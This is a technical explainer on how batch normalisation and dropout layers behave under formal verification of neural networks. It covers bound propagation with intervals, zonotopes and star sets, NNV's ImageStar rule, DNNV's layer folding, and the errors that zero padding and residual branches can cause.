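# Batch normalisation and dropout layers in formal neural network verification

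## What the two layers compute and what a verifier must bound

Engineers add batch normalisation and dropout layers to neural networks to improve training. Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network to keep their average and spread steady during training. Dropout sets some of those numbers to zero at random, which keeps the network from fitting its training examples too closely. Both layers normally compute one function during training and a different one in use. This complicates formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a network behaves correctly on every input in some set, because a proof about one function may not hold for the other.

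### The verification problem

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into another, such as a score for each class of object the image might show. Many of its layers are affine maps, which multiply by a fixed matrix and add a fixed vector. Activation functions between them act on each number (each "neuron") separately. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

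Researchers most often study robustness, the property that a small change to an input should not change the predicted class. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) gives the example of an image c that belongs to class 1. The network must also predict class 1 for every image x whose pixels each differ from those of c by at most 0.1. Testing cannot prove this because there are infinitely many such images, and even those a computer can store are far too many to test.

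Set-based verification works on the whole set of permitted inputs instead of a single input. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, compute an enclosure, a set that contains every output the network can give for those inputs. They compare it with the unsafe set, which holds every output where some wrong class outscores the right one. If the two sets do not overlap, the network is robust on that input set. If they do, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist of outputs that no permitted input produces. The enclosure must be sound, which means it includes every real output, but it may be loose, which means it also includes others. A loose enclosure often fails to prove robustness even when the network is robust.

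In a small example network, the inputs x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3 can each vary by up to 0.1. Two hidden neurons compute h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and each is followed by a ReLU. The score for class 1 is h₁ and the score for class 2 is h₂ + 0.3, so at the starting point class 1 scores 0.9 and class 2 scores 0.6. Both hidden neurons stay positive over the whole input set, so the ReLUs change nothing and class 1's margin is h₁ − h₂ − 0.3 = 2x₂ − 0.3. Since x₂ is at least 0.2, the margin is at least 0.1 and the network is robust. Whether a verifier can prove this depends on how it represents the sets of possible values between layers.

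### Intervals, zonotopes, star sets and linear bounds

The simplest description gives each neuron one lower and one upper bound. Carrying these intervals through the network layer by layer is called interval bound propagation (IBP). For an affine map, IBP multiplies each bound by its weight, swaps the two ends where the weight is negative, and adds up the results. In the example, h₁ lies in [0.7, 1.1] and h₂ in [0.1, 0.5], so the smallest margin the intervals allow is 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the proof fails. This margin needs h₁ = 0.7 and h₂ = 0.5 together, which would require x₂ = 0.1, a value outside the input set. IBP cannot rule out this pair because intervals do not record how two neurons are related. Albarghouthi gives a starker example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the interval bound is [−1, 1].

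Zonotopes keep the relation between h₁ and h₂. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of directions, each weighted by a shared unknown between −1 and 1. With unknowns e₁ and e₂, the inputs are 0.6 + 0.1e₁ and 0.3 + 0.1e₂, so h₁ = 0.9 + 0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂ and h₂ = 0.3 + 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂. In the margin the e₁ terms cancel, leaving 0.3 + 0.2e₂, whose minimum of 0.1 is the true minimum. An affine map turns a zonotope into another zonotope without loss, and computing a neuron's range takes only a sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

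A star set has the same form, except that the weights may satisfy any list of linear constraints, not just bounds of −1 and 1. Under an affine map with matrix W and vector b, the centre c becomes Wc + b, each direction v becomes Wv, and the constraints stay the same (*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, 2023). Cutting a star along a plane is just as easy, since it only adds a constraint. *NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool built around star sets, notes that both operations are easier for stars than for polyhedra.

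The version for images, the ImageStar, comes from *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020). The paper's smallest example is a 4 × 4 grey image in which one pixel may shift by −2 to 2. Representing it takes one anchor image, one direction image and one unknown. Because of the extra freedom, finding the exact range of a single pixel requires solving a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints). Tran and colleagues estimate that, at 0.01 seconds per program, finding every pixel's range in a 224 × 224 × 32 set would take about 10 hours. They therefore compute quick, rough ranges first and solve linear programs only where those leave doubt.

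Linear bounds enclose each neuron's value between two linear functions of earlier neurons. The verifier passes these bounds through an affine layer by substituting one linear expression into another.

ReLU is harder because of its kink at zero. If a neuron's range is entirely positive, the ReLU changes nothing, and if it is entirely negative the output is zero; both are affine. When the range runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the ReLU bends the set, and a zonotope cannot in general follow the bend. Albarghouthi encloses it in a parallelogram:

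λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ λx + u(1 − λ), with λ = u/(u − l).

For inputs between −1 and 1, this gives a lower bound of 0.5x and an upper bound of 0.5x + 0.5. The output range is then −0.5 to 1, although ReLU never returns a negative number. An interval would have given the correct range of 0 to 1 but would not have recorded how the output depends on the input. Koller and colleagues arrive at the same parallelogram by drawing a line with slope λ and measuring its largest errors, which for ReLU requires checking only the points l, 0 and u. These errors accumulate from layer to layer. Star sets can avoid them by splitting at zero and treating each side exactly, but every neuron whose input range straddles zero may double the number of sets. An efficient exact method for the general case is unlikely because, as Koller and colleagues point out, the exact problem is NP-hard even when ReLU is the only activation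 function.

Verifiers can propagate a zonotope, a star set or a linear bound through an affine layer without losing precision, but a nonlinear layer makes them either lose precision or take more time. For batch normalisation and dropout, most of the difficulty depends on whether the layer is affine in the mode that the verifier analyses.

### Batch normalisation

Networks learn from small groups of examples at a time, called mini-batches or simply batches. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed a layer that takes the values of one neuron across the batch, computes their mean μ and variance σ², and replaces each value x with

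y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β along with its weights, which allows the layer to undo the normalisation if that turns out best. If ε is ignored, setting γ to the standard deviation and β to the mean returns the original x. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, each channel has one mean and one variance, computed over all positions in the image and all examples in the batch.

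With batch statistics, the output for one input depends on the other inputs in the batch. Suppose a neuron has the value 2 for some image, with γ = 1, β = 0 and ε negligible. If the other two images in the batch give 0 and 1, the mean is 1, the variance is 2/3, and the normalised value is about 1.22. If they give 3 and 4, the mean is 3 and the normalised value is about −1.22. A ReLU after the layer would leave the first value unchanged and set the second to zero, although the image is the same.

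Ioffe and Szegedy accepted this in training because it makes training efficient, but not afterwards, when "we want the output to depend only on the input, deterministically". In use, therefore, the layer applies the same formula with fixed statistics, a mean and variance stored after training and used for every input. Now γ, μ, σ², ε and β are all constants, and the formula rearranges to

y = ax + b, with a = γ/√(σ² + ε) and b = β − aμ.

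With fixed μ and σ², batch normalisation is an affine map. A verifier such as NNV can propagate sets through it exactly, or a tool such as DNNV can first merge it into a neighbouring affine layer (folding). Neither approach works with batch statistics, because μ and σ² then depend on x, so changing x changes both the numerator and the square root in the denominator.

There are two usual ways to obtain the stored values. One is a final pass: freeze the trained network, run many training batches through it and average their statistics. Ioffe and Szegedy multiply the averaged variance by m/(m − 1), where m is the batch size, because the variance within a small sample tends to underestimate the true one. The other is a moving average, which the software updates at every training step:

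μ ← λμ + (1 − λ)μ(batch), and likewise for σ²,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly old batches fade. As *Exponential Moving Average Normalization for Self-supervised and Semi-supervised Learning* (2021) explains, this spares the engineer an extra stage of gathering statistics, and many implementations use it. MATLAB offers both: MathWorks' *batchNormalizationLayer* documents a "moving" option and a "population" option, the latter of which goes through the training data once more at the end.

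The two methods can give different networks. Wu and Johnson (2021) trained a ResNet-50 image classifier with batches of 8,192 images in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, and compared moving averages with statistics recomputed from the frozen network. After 30 of 100 passes through the data, validation error was 52.8% with the moving average and 39.4% with the recomputed statistics. The network was changing fast, and the moving average still included values from earlier versions of it. By the end of training, the errors were 24.0% with the moving average and 23.7% with the recomputed statistics. The final gap was wider in a network that normalised over only two images at a time, with errors of 35.5% and 32.0%.

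A poor estimate of the statistics makes the network less accurate, but it doesn't make the layer harder to bound or the bounds less sound. However, a and b depend on the stored values, so an engineer who recomputes the statistics after verification changes the function and needs a new proof.

Evaluation mode does not guarantee fixed statistics either. PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, keeps running estimates by default, but if `track_running_stats` is False, it uses batch statistics in evaluation too. In ONNX, a common exchange format for trained networks, the model file specifies the mode. The *BatchNormalization* operator has one formula for each mode, and its `training_mode` setting selects between them.

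### Dropout

Dropout has no statistics to store. In training, the layer draws a random mask m for each pass, with one entry per neuron: 0 with drop probability p, and 1 otherwise. The usual form today is

y = mx/(1 − p) in training, and y = x in use.

Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average unchanged. With p = 0.5, a neuron with the value 3 becomes 0 half the time and 6 half the time, which averages to 3, the same value it has with dropout off. PyTorch's *Dropout* uses this scaling, draws a new mask on every forward call in training, and is the identity function in evaluation. ONNX's *Dropout* drops and scales neurons in the same way, but only if `training_mode` is true.

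Older networks may follow the original convention, which leaves surviving values unchanged in training (y = mx) and scales all values down in use (y = (1 − p)x). The neuron above would then be 0 or 3 in training and 1.5 in use. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019) treats the two conventions as having the same effect. Its text gives the multiplier in use as p, the chance of dropping a neuron, but its formula correctly has 1 − p. For verification, the convention matters only because a tool that deletes the dropout layers from a network using the original convention must keep the factor 1 − p, or it will analyse a network with the wrong values.

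Under either convention the layer is affine when the network is in use, and under today's convention it leaves its input unchanged. The output with dropout off usually differs from the average output of all the random networks, because the ReLU of an average can differ from the average of the ReLU outputs. Suppose the neuron above feeds a second one that computes ReLU(h − 4). With dropout off, h is 3 and the output is 0. With dropout on, h is 0 or 6, so the output is 0 or 2, and the average is 1. This difference matters for Monte Carlo dropout, in which engineers leave dropout on in use and average several random passes, often to gauge how uncertain the network is. A proof about the network with dropout off does not bound that average.

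### Three questions about any guarantee

When a network contains either layer, the claim that it is robust is incomplete unless the reader knows which function the verifier analysed. That function depends on the stored statistics, the scaling convention, the mode settings and the arithmetic. Albarghouthi notes that a proof over the real numbers may fail for the rounded numbers that a computer uses.

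A claim about every x in a set is complete if the output for x depends only on x. If the output also depends on the rest of the batch, the claim must specify those other inputs too, either as fixed values or as inputs that can vary within their own sets, and a proof for one batch does not apply to another.

Dropout may also make the output random, so that a single input has up to 2ⁿ possible outputs for n neurons with dropout. A guarantee might cover all of these outputs, their average, or the probability that a random pass is safe. Covering every output is the most demanding option, and it can fail because of a dropout mask that almost never occurs.

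| Case | Function to bound | Depends on other inputs? | Random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation with fixed statistics | The network in use | No | No |
| Batch normalisation after folding | A rewritten network meant to compute the same function | No | No |
| Batch normalisation in a binarised network (values limited to −1 and 1) | The network in use, with the layer turned into an integer threshold | No | No |
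| Batch normalisation with statistics computed at run time | The network together with its batch | Yes | No |
| Certified training (training on a loss computed from bounds) | The network at the current training step | Yes, if the bounds use batch statistics | No, for a given batch |
| Dropout off, or one fixed mask | One ordinary network | No | No |
| Dropout with any mask allowed | Every network that a mask can produce | No | Yes |
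| Monte Carlo dropout | An average over random masks | No | Yes |

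## NNV: passing sets through a batch normalisation layer with fixed statistics

With fixed statistics, batch normalisation is the affine map y = ax + b, where a = γ/√(σ² + ε) and b = β − aμ. Tran and colleagues worked out how this map transforms an ImageStar and implemented their method in NNV. Their rule is exact, so the output set contains every value the layer can produce from the input set and no others.

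### Lemma 4 and its proof

Let an ImageStar contain every image c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ whose weights satisfy the linear constraints P. By Lemma 4 of the paper, a batch normalisation layer with fixed statistics turns this set into another ImageStar, with

c′ = ac + b, vᵢ′ = avᵢ, P′ = P.

In a convolutional network, a and b have one entry per channel, so the layer multiplies every pixel in a channel by the same factor and adds the same offset.

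Tran and colleagues prove the lemma in one line by noting that the layer is two affine maps in a row. The first subtracts μ and divides by √(σ² + ε), and the second multiplies by γ and adds β. Applying the affine rule for star sets twice turns the anchor c into γ(c − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β, which equals ac + b, and each direction v into av.

The proof can also start from a single image. Take any x in the input set, with weights α that satisfy P. The layer's output is

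ax + b = (ac + b) + α₁(av₁) + … + αₘ(avₘ),

which is the member of the new set with the same weights, so the new set misses nothing. In the other direction, any weights that satisfy P pick out one image in the new set and one in the old set, and the layer maps the old image to the new one. The new set therefore contains nothing extra. This works even if γ = 0 in some channel: every pixel there becomes β, and the formulas give an anchor of β and directions of zero.

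The constraints stay the same because they restrict the weights, not the pixel values. In the paper's 4 × 4 example, the pixel that can shift has the value 4 + α, with α between −2 and 2, so it ranges from 2 to 6. If a = −0.5 and b = 1, the layer changes the pixel's value to −1 − 0.5α, which ranges from −2 to 0, while α still lies between −2 and 2.

Max pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small block of pixels, is much harder to analyse on the same image. One block contains both 4 + α and a pixel fixed at 3, and α determines which is larger. An exact analysis has to split the set in two at α = −1. The approximate analysis avoids the split by adding a new unknown with three constraints. Batch normalisation with fixed statistics needs no splits, new unknowns or linear programs.

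### The same rule for other representations

An interval [l, u] becomes [al + b, au + b] if a is positive or zero, and [au + b, al + b] if a is negative, which happens when γ is negative. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, give the same rule for multiplying an interval by a number in their verifier, PyRAT. The width of the interval is multiplied by |a|, and b only shifts the interval.

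Lemma 4 also covers zonotopes, which are a special case of star sets. In the matrix notation of *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), the affine map's matrix W has the values of a on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A negative value in a needs no special treatment here because it reverses the signs of some coefficients, and a zonotope's range depends only on their absolute values.

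A verifier that propagates linear bounds backwards starts by writing the quantity to be bounded, such as the margin between two classes, as a weighted sum of the layer's outputs, c₁y₁ + … + cₙyₙ + d. It then replaces each yᵢ with aᵢhᵢ + bᵢ, where hᵢ is the layer's input. The coefficient of hᵢ becomes cᵢaᵢ, and the constant becomes d plus the sum of the cᵢbᵢ. Since yᵢ equals aᵢhᵢ + bᵢ exactly, this step does not loosen the bounds.

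The sign of a matters if h comes from a ReLU, because the verifier must replace h with one of the ReLU's two linear bounds. For an upper bound on the total, it uses the upper line if the coefficient of h is positive and the lower line if it is negative, so a negative γ reverses the choice.

### A worked example with two neurons

Let x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and let h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both h₁ and h₂ lie in [−2, 2]. The batch normalisation layer has

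μ = (1, 0), σ² + ε = (4, 0.25), γ = (2, −1), β = (0, 1).

For h₁ the scale is 2/√4 = 1 and the shift is 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. For h₂ the scale is −1/√0.25 = −2 and the shift is 1. The layer therefore computes y₁ = h₁ − 1 and y₂ = −2h₂ + 1.

The interval for y₁ is [−3, 1]. For y₂, the input's upper bound gives the lower bound, −2 × 2 + 1 = −3, and the input's lower bound gives the upper bound, −2 × (−2) + 1 = 5. Both intervals are exact. If the next layer adds y₁ and y₂, the interval for the sum is [−6, 6].

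As a zonotope with unknowns e₁ and e₂, the inputs to the layer are h₁ = e₁ + e₂ and h₂ = e₁ − e₂, and the outputs are

y₁ = −1 + e₁ + e₂ and y₂ = 1 − 2e₁ + 2e₂.

Separately, y₁ and y₂ have the same ranges as before. Their sum is −e₁ + 3e₂, whose true range is [−4, 4]. Backward propagation gives the same answer, rewriting y₁ + y₂ as h₁ − 2h₂ and then as −x₁ + 3x₂.

The interval bound of 6 again comes from a pair that no input produces, y₁ = 1 with y₂ = 5.

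### Where the looseness comes from

The intervals had already lost the relation between the two neurons before batch normalisation. The possible pairs (h₁, h₂) form a diamond of area 8 with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The two intervals describe the square around it, which has area 16. Batch normalisation doubles both areas, to 16 and 32, so the intervals still cover twice the true area after the layer.

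This holds in general because the layer scales and shifts each coordinate separately, which maps a box exactly onto another box. A matrix that mixes coordinates, like the one that produced h₁ and h₂, usually maps a box to a tilted shape, and intervals can only describe the larger box around it.

The factor |a| can still be large. With γ = 1 and σ² + ε = 0.0001, it is 100, so the layer makes every interval 100 times wider. This loses no precision, because the true range widens by the same factor. Any slack from earlier layers also grows by that factor, which matters more in certified training, where the loss depends on the bounds.

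A large |a| doesn't by itself mean that a network is hard to verify. If we multiply the weights and biases of the preceding affine layer by 10 and recompute the statistics, the mean and standard deviation grow tenfold. a therefore becomes ten times smaller (ignoring ε), and the outputs and their bounds stay the same.

The scales affect how much precision a later layer loses. Without batch normalisation, the sum in the example would be h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, with a true range of [−2, 2] and an interval bound of [−4, 4], which is twice as wide. With batch normalisation, the interval bound is only one and a half times as wide as the true range. The shift can also matter at the next ReLU. Since y₁ lies in [−3, 1], its range spans the ReLU's kink at zero. If β were 3 instead of 0 for that neuron, y₁ would lie in [0, 4] and the ReLU would change nothing.

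Verification often loses precision at residual connections, which add a layer's output to a value from earlier in the network. Suppose h lies in [−2, 2], a batch normalisation layer with a = −0.5 and b = 0 produces −0.5h, and the network adds h back. The result is 0.5h, which lies in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic adds [−2, 2] and [−1, 1] and gets [−3, 3], which is three times too wide. In general, the true width is |1 + a| times the width of h, while interval arithmetic gives 1 + |a| times the width of h, so its result is too wide exactly when a is negative.

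A zonotope avoids this loss only if the verifier keeps track of the unknowns shared by the two branches when it adds them. Lemesle and colleagues do this by adding the coefficients of each shared unknown. With h = 2e and a normalised branch of −e, the sum is 2e − e = e, which has the correct range. A Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of the other, treats the branches as independent and gives [−3, 3] again. Real residual branches usually also contain convolutions and ReLUs, so even a verifier that tracks shared unknowns may lose some precision at the ReLUs.

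### What the 2020 experiments verified

Tran and colleagues tested ImageStars on three classifiers of MNIST handwritten digits, with accuracies of 98%, 99.7% and 99.9%. For each of 100 correctly classified images, they let every pixel with a brightness of at least d (on a scale of 0 to 255) take any value from 0 to δ times its original value. With d = 240, this affected an average of 25 pixels per image.

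They compared approximate ImageStars with their own NNV implementations of two earlier methods, DeepZ's zonotopes and DeepPoly's linear bounds. At d = 240 and δ = 0.015, ImageStars proved robustness for 71 images on the small network and 88 on the medium one. The linear-bound method proved 65 and 38. On the large network, it ran out of memory at this setting, while ImageStars proved 99 cases. The zonotope method proved none on any network.

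That last result probably understates how well zonotopes perform. In an appendix, Tran and colleagues ran ERAN, a separate tool that includes the zonotope method DeepZ, on a network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Of the 48 images that the network classified correctly, ERAN verified 44 at the largest perturbation and ImageStars verified 46. ERAN took 129 seconds and ImageStars took 468. The network and data differ from those in the MNIST tests.

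The paper also tests VGG16 and VGG19, two large image classifiers. It uses 20 photographs of bell peppers and an adversarial version of each, meaning a slightly altered copy that the network misclassifies. The inputs to be verified lie on a short segment of the line from each original to its altered copy. Each segment starts 96% to 98% of the way to the altered copy and covers at most 0.0000002 of the whole distance. The paper proved robustness for 85% of the images on VGG16 and 95% to 100% on VGG19, and linear bounds did equally well. In a separate test on one image, 98% of the way along, exact analysis found an input that VGG19 classified as a strawberry, while the approximate analysis was inconclusive.

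These input sets are tiny, and the authors argue that all such methods, including theirs, handle large networks only when the input set is small. They calculate that 100 splits in VGG19's first ReLU layer would produce an approximate set that takes about 2.4 GB to store.

None of the experiments measures the batch normalisation rule separately. The layer-by-layer timings for VGG19 cover convolutional, fully connected, max pooling and ReLU layers, with max pooling and ReLU taking most of the time. The proof of Lemma 4 is enough to establish that the rule is exact. The rule takes little computation because its formula needs one multiplication per stored number and one addition per anchor pixel.

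### How NNV and CORA handle the layer now

NNV's developers published NNV 3.0 in 2026. NNV's current documentation, *Supported Architectures & Layers*, lists batch normalisation as "fused with preceding conv/FC during verification", meaning that NNV merges it into the convolutional or fully connected layer before it. In exact arithmetic, merging the layers gives the same set as applying Lemma 4 separately. NNV also has a general layer that multiplies each element by a scale and adds an offset, as batch normalisation with fixed statistics does.

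CORA is a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich. Its developers reported significant improvements to its neural network verification in the release notes for CORA (2025). *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how CORA represents the input set as a zonotope and propagates it through the network. For control systems, its developers use polynomial zonotopes, in which the unknowns can also appear in products and powers, according to the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). Both kinds of set pass through an affine map exactly. CORA's overview page, *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, does not discuss batch normalisation separately, but with fixed statistics the layer needs only the affine rule.

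Both tools can import networks from ONNX files and from MATLAB. The ONNX batch normalisation operator takes the stored mean and variance as inputs named `input_mean` and `input_var`, and γ and β as `scale` and `B`. A verifier can compute a and b from these and the value of ε in the file before it processes any input set.

Current verifiers use all of these representations. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds, came first. PyRAT, which offers intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds, came third, NNV fifth and CORA sixth. The ranking depends on how the tools perform on whole networks and on their search strategies, so it does not show which tool handles batch normalisation best.

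The rule is exact for real numbers, but computers round their results. To stay sound, PyRAT can round each operation in the most pessimistic direction, which widens the bounds slightly. Lemesle and colleagues note that this mode runs only on ordinary processors and that users can turn it off for speed. Ladner and colleagues note that the competition's reference software also rounds, so its result can differ from a verifier's when an output lies extremely close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

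## DNNV: rewriting the network so that batch normalisation disappears

NNV has a rule for passing sets through batch normalisation with fixed statistics, but many verifiers of its generation had no such rule. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) addresses this by rewriting the network before the verifier runs. The program reads a network in ONNX format and a property to prove. It replaces operations that the chosen verifier does not support, translates the result into that verifier's input format, and starts the verifier. Batch normalisation with fixed statistics is affine, so DNNV can merge it into a neighbouring affine layer without changing the function the network computes.

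### Why many verifiers lacked the layer

The rule for batch normalisation takes one line of algebra, so the obstacle to supporting it was mostly the work of building and maintaining tools. In a verifier like DeepPoly, each new operation needs its own rule for propagating bounds and a proof that the rule is sound. Most test networks also came in the format of the tool that introduced them, which probably gave developers little reason to support layers their own networks did not contain.

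Some input formats could not represent batch normalisation layers. Neurify, for example, requires a series of convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, all with ReLU activations. ERAN, nnenum, Marabou and VeriNet could all read ONNX files, but this shared format helped only partly because each tool supported a limited set of operations. Shriver and colleagues counted 22 for ERAN, 15 for nnenum, and 12 each for Marabou and VeriNet, compared with 31 for DNNV.

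### Merging the layer into the one before it

Suppose a linear layer computes h = Wx + b₀ and batch normalisation follows it. With a = γ/√(σ² + ε), the two layers together compute

y = a(h − μ) + β = a(Wx + b₀ − μ) + β.

Multiplying out gives a single linear layer, y = W′x + b₀′, with

W′ = diag(a)W and b₀′ = a(b₀ − μ) + β.

Here diag(a) is the diagonal matrix of the factors a, so multiplying W by it scales each row of W by the corresponding neuron's factor.

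For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, let

W = [1 2; 3 −1], b₀ = (1, 0), μ = (2, 1), σ² + ε = (4, 1), γ = (1, −2), β = (1, 3),

where the semicolon separates the rows of W. The factors are a = (1/√4, −2/√1) = (0.5, −2). The first row of W′ is therefore 0.5 × (1, 2) = (0.5, 1), and the second is −2 × (3, −1) = (−6, 2). The new biases are 0.5 × (1 − 2) + 1 = 0.5 and −2 × (0 − 1) + 3 = 5.

At x = (2, 1), the original linear layer gives h = (5, 5), and batch normalisation turns this into 0.5 × (5 − 2) + 1 = 2.5 and −2 × (5 − 1) + 3 = −5. The merged layer gives 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 and −6 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 5 = −5.

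Folding works the same way for a convolution. Each output channel has its own kernel, a small grid of weights that slides over the image, and folding multiplies every weight in that kernel by the channel's a. If the convolution has no bias, b₀ is zero, and the merged layer has a bias of β − aμ.

Folding backward leaves interval bounds unchanged in exact arithmetic, because IBP multiplies their width by |a| whether it applies the factor separately or as part of W′. Folding can still help indirectly, because DNNV also merges two consecutive linear layers into one. In the earlier two-neuron example, merging all three layers into −x₁ + 3x₂ gives the exact range [−4, 4] instead of [−6, 6]. This only helps where no activation function separates the two linear layers.

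Some researchers put the layer after nearly every linear layer. Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella (2020), in *NeVer 2.0*, describe a prototype that trains, prunes and verifies networks in which every hidden layer computes

ReLU(BN(Wx + b₀)),

where BN stands for batch normalisation. The output layer is linear, with no normalisation. Every normalisation layer in this design directly follows a linear layer, so backward folding can remove them all and leave only linear layers and ReLUs.

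NeVer 2.0 also uses γ to prune networks, which makes them smaller. A method called network slimming removes neurons with a small γ because they contribute little variation. Guidotti and colleagues tested it with three external verifiers, Marabou, ERAN and MIPVerify. With one pruning setting on an MNIST network, Marabou's score rose from 0 to 18 and ERAN's from 0 to 20. ERAN already scored 20 after the special training that precedes slimming, before any neurons were removed. The gains were smaller with the other two settings.

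### Turning the layer into a convolution

If a batch normalisation layer has no suitable layer before it, DNNV turns it into a convolution with a single-pixel kernel. Output channel i is input channel i multiplied by aᵢ, plus βᵢ − aᵢμᵢ. For three channels with factors 2, 0.5 and −1, the kernel is a 3 × 3 matrix with those numbers on the diagonal. The network keeps the same number of layers, but a verifier that supports convolutions no longer needs a rule for batch normalisation. This does not help with a tool like Reluplex, which does not support convolutions either.

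Shriver and colleagues name Neurify and Marabou as verifiers that can analyse networks with batch normalisation only because of these rewrites. They also measured DNNV's effect more broadly by checking which of 13 verifiers could run on each of 19 benchmarks from the literature. They excluded 24 of the 247 verifier-benchmark pairs because the networks use activation functions that the verifier cannot handle. Of the remaining 223 pairs, 68 (30%) worked without DNNV and 166 (74%) worked with it. With DNNV, nnenum could run on 13 benchmarks instead of 1, and Planet on 16 instead of 5.

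The rise comes from all of DNNV's transformations together. DNNV also translates file formats, rewrites properties into forms that each verifier accepts, and includes six other network simplifications, such as deleting operations that do nothing. The descriptions of the 19 benchmarks do not mention batch normalisation, so it is unclear whether folding contributed to the gain. A verifier also counts as supporting a benchmark if it can run on that benchmark, even if it times out on every problem.

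### After a ReLU, and before zero padding

Some networks apply the activation function before batch normalisation. If that function is a ReLU, we cannot in general fold batch normalisation backward through it. Suppose the ReLU's input is h = −3, and batch normalisation has scale a = 2 and shift b = β − aμ = 1. The ReLU returns 0, and batch normalisation then gives 1. If we apply the scale and shift before the ReLU instead, the ReLU receives 2 × (−3) + 1 = −5 and returns 0.

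Folding forward into the next linear layer avoids this problem. If that layer has weights V and bias c, then

V(ax + b) + c = V diag(a)x + (Vb + c),

so the new weights are V diag(a) and the new bias is Vb + c. The scale now multiplies the columns of the matrix, because it acts on the layer's inputs.

Forward folding fails for convolutions with zero padding, which add a border of zeros around the image so that the kernel can cover pixels at the edge. The original network adds these zeros after batch normalisation, so the border contributes nothing. But the folded bias Vb + c includes the shift b for every input to the kernel, even those in the border.

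A one-dimensional example shows the error. Let the input be (2, 4, 6), with a = 0.5 and b = 1, so that batch normalisation gives (2, 3, 4). The next layer adds each value to its two neighbours and uses a zero beyond each end. Its correct output is

0 + 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.

Forward folding gives three weights of 0.5 and a bias of 3 × 1 = 3. On the original input the folded layer computes

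0.5 × (0 + 2 + 4) + 3 = 6, 0.5 × (2 + 4 + 6) + 3 = 9, 0.5 × (4 + 6 + 0) + 3 = 8.

The middle value is right and both ends are too high by 1. A verifier could prove a property of this folded network that is false for the original.

Padding with −b/a instead of zero would fix this, because batch normalisation maps −b/a to 0. In the example, −b/a is −2, and the first output becomes 0.5 × (−2 + 2 + 4) + 3 = 5, the correct value. However, this padding requires a nonzero a in each channel and usually a different value for each one, whereas an ordinary convolution pads every channel with zeros. DNNV avoids the problem by merging a normalisation layer that it has turned into a convolution with the following convolution only if neither uses zero padding.

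Backward folding does not have this problem. When the convolution comes first, its output already accounts for the padding, and batch normalisation applies the same scale and shift to every output pixel.

### Across additions and branches

If batch normalisation comes directly after a convolution and before a residual addition, backward folding changes only that convolution.

Batch normalisation after the addition has to be spread over both branches, since

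a(u + v) + b = au + av + b.

Both branches need the factor a, but only one should receive the shift b. With u = 3, v = 1, a = 2 and b = 5, the correct result is 13. Applying the usual backward formula to both branches adds the shift twice and gives (2 × 3 + 5) + (2 × 1 + 5) = 18. If one branch is a direct connection from an earlier ReLU, it has no weights to absorb the factor, and backward folding fails.

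Backward folding also causes a problem when a convolution's output h goes both to batch normalisation and to a second branch, because both then receive ah + b. If the second branch starts with a linear layer Vh + c, we can undo the change by replacing its weights with V diag(1/a) and its bias with c − V(b/a), where the divisions apply neuron by neuron. For example, let h = 4, a = 0.5 and b = 1, and let the second branch compute 2h + 1 = 9. After folding, the convolution outputs 3, and the second branch must compute 4 × 3 − 3, which is also 9.

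This correction is impossible if any entry of a is zero, because the layer then erases information that the second branch needs. If the second branch starts with a zero-padded convolution, the correction gives wrong border values for the same reason that forward folding does. If it starts with a ReLU, there are no weights to correct. An alternative is to give each branch its own copy of the convolution and fold the batch normalisation into only one copy, but this makes the network larger.

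### A condition for folding

Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022), in *To Fold or Not to Fold*, give a condition that covers these placements. They wanted to make networks run faster, since a folded network has fewer steps to compute in sequence. The usual method folds batch normalisation layers only along a simple chain and skips any that involve additions or branches.

Their condition treats the network as a graph in which each layer is a node. Starting from the batch normalisation layer N, follow the connections outwards. Continue through operations that scaling and shifting can cross, such as additions and concatenations, and stop at each layer with weights (convolutional or fully connected) or activation function. Side branches count too. The nodes on the input side form a set C_in, and those on the output side form a set C_out. By their Theorem 1, the layer can be folded if and only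 if at least one of these sets satisfies two requirements:

1. It contains something other than N.
2. Every endpoint other than N is a layer with weights.

When a batch normalisation layer sits after a convolution and before a ReLU, the set C_in ends at the convolution, so the layer can fold backward into it. When it sits after a ReLU and before a convolution, it can fold forward into the convolution. Between two ReLUs, it cannot fold in either direction. If the preceding convolution also feeds a ReLU on a side branch, C_in has an endpoint without weights, and folding is possible only if C_out meets the condition.

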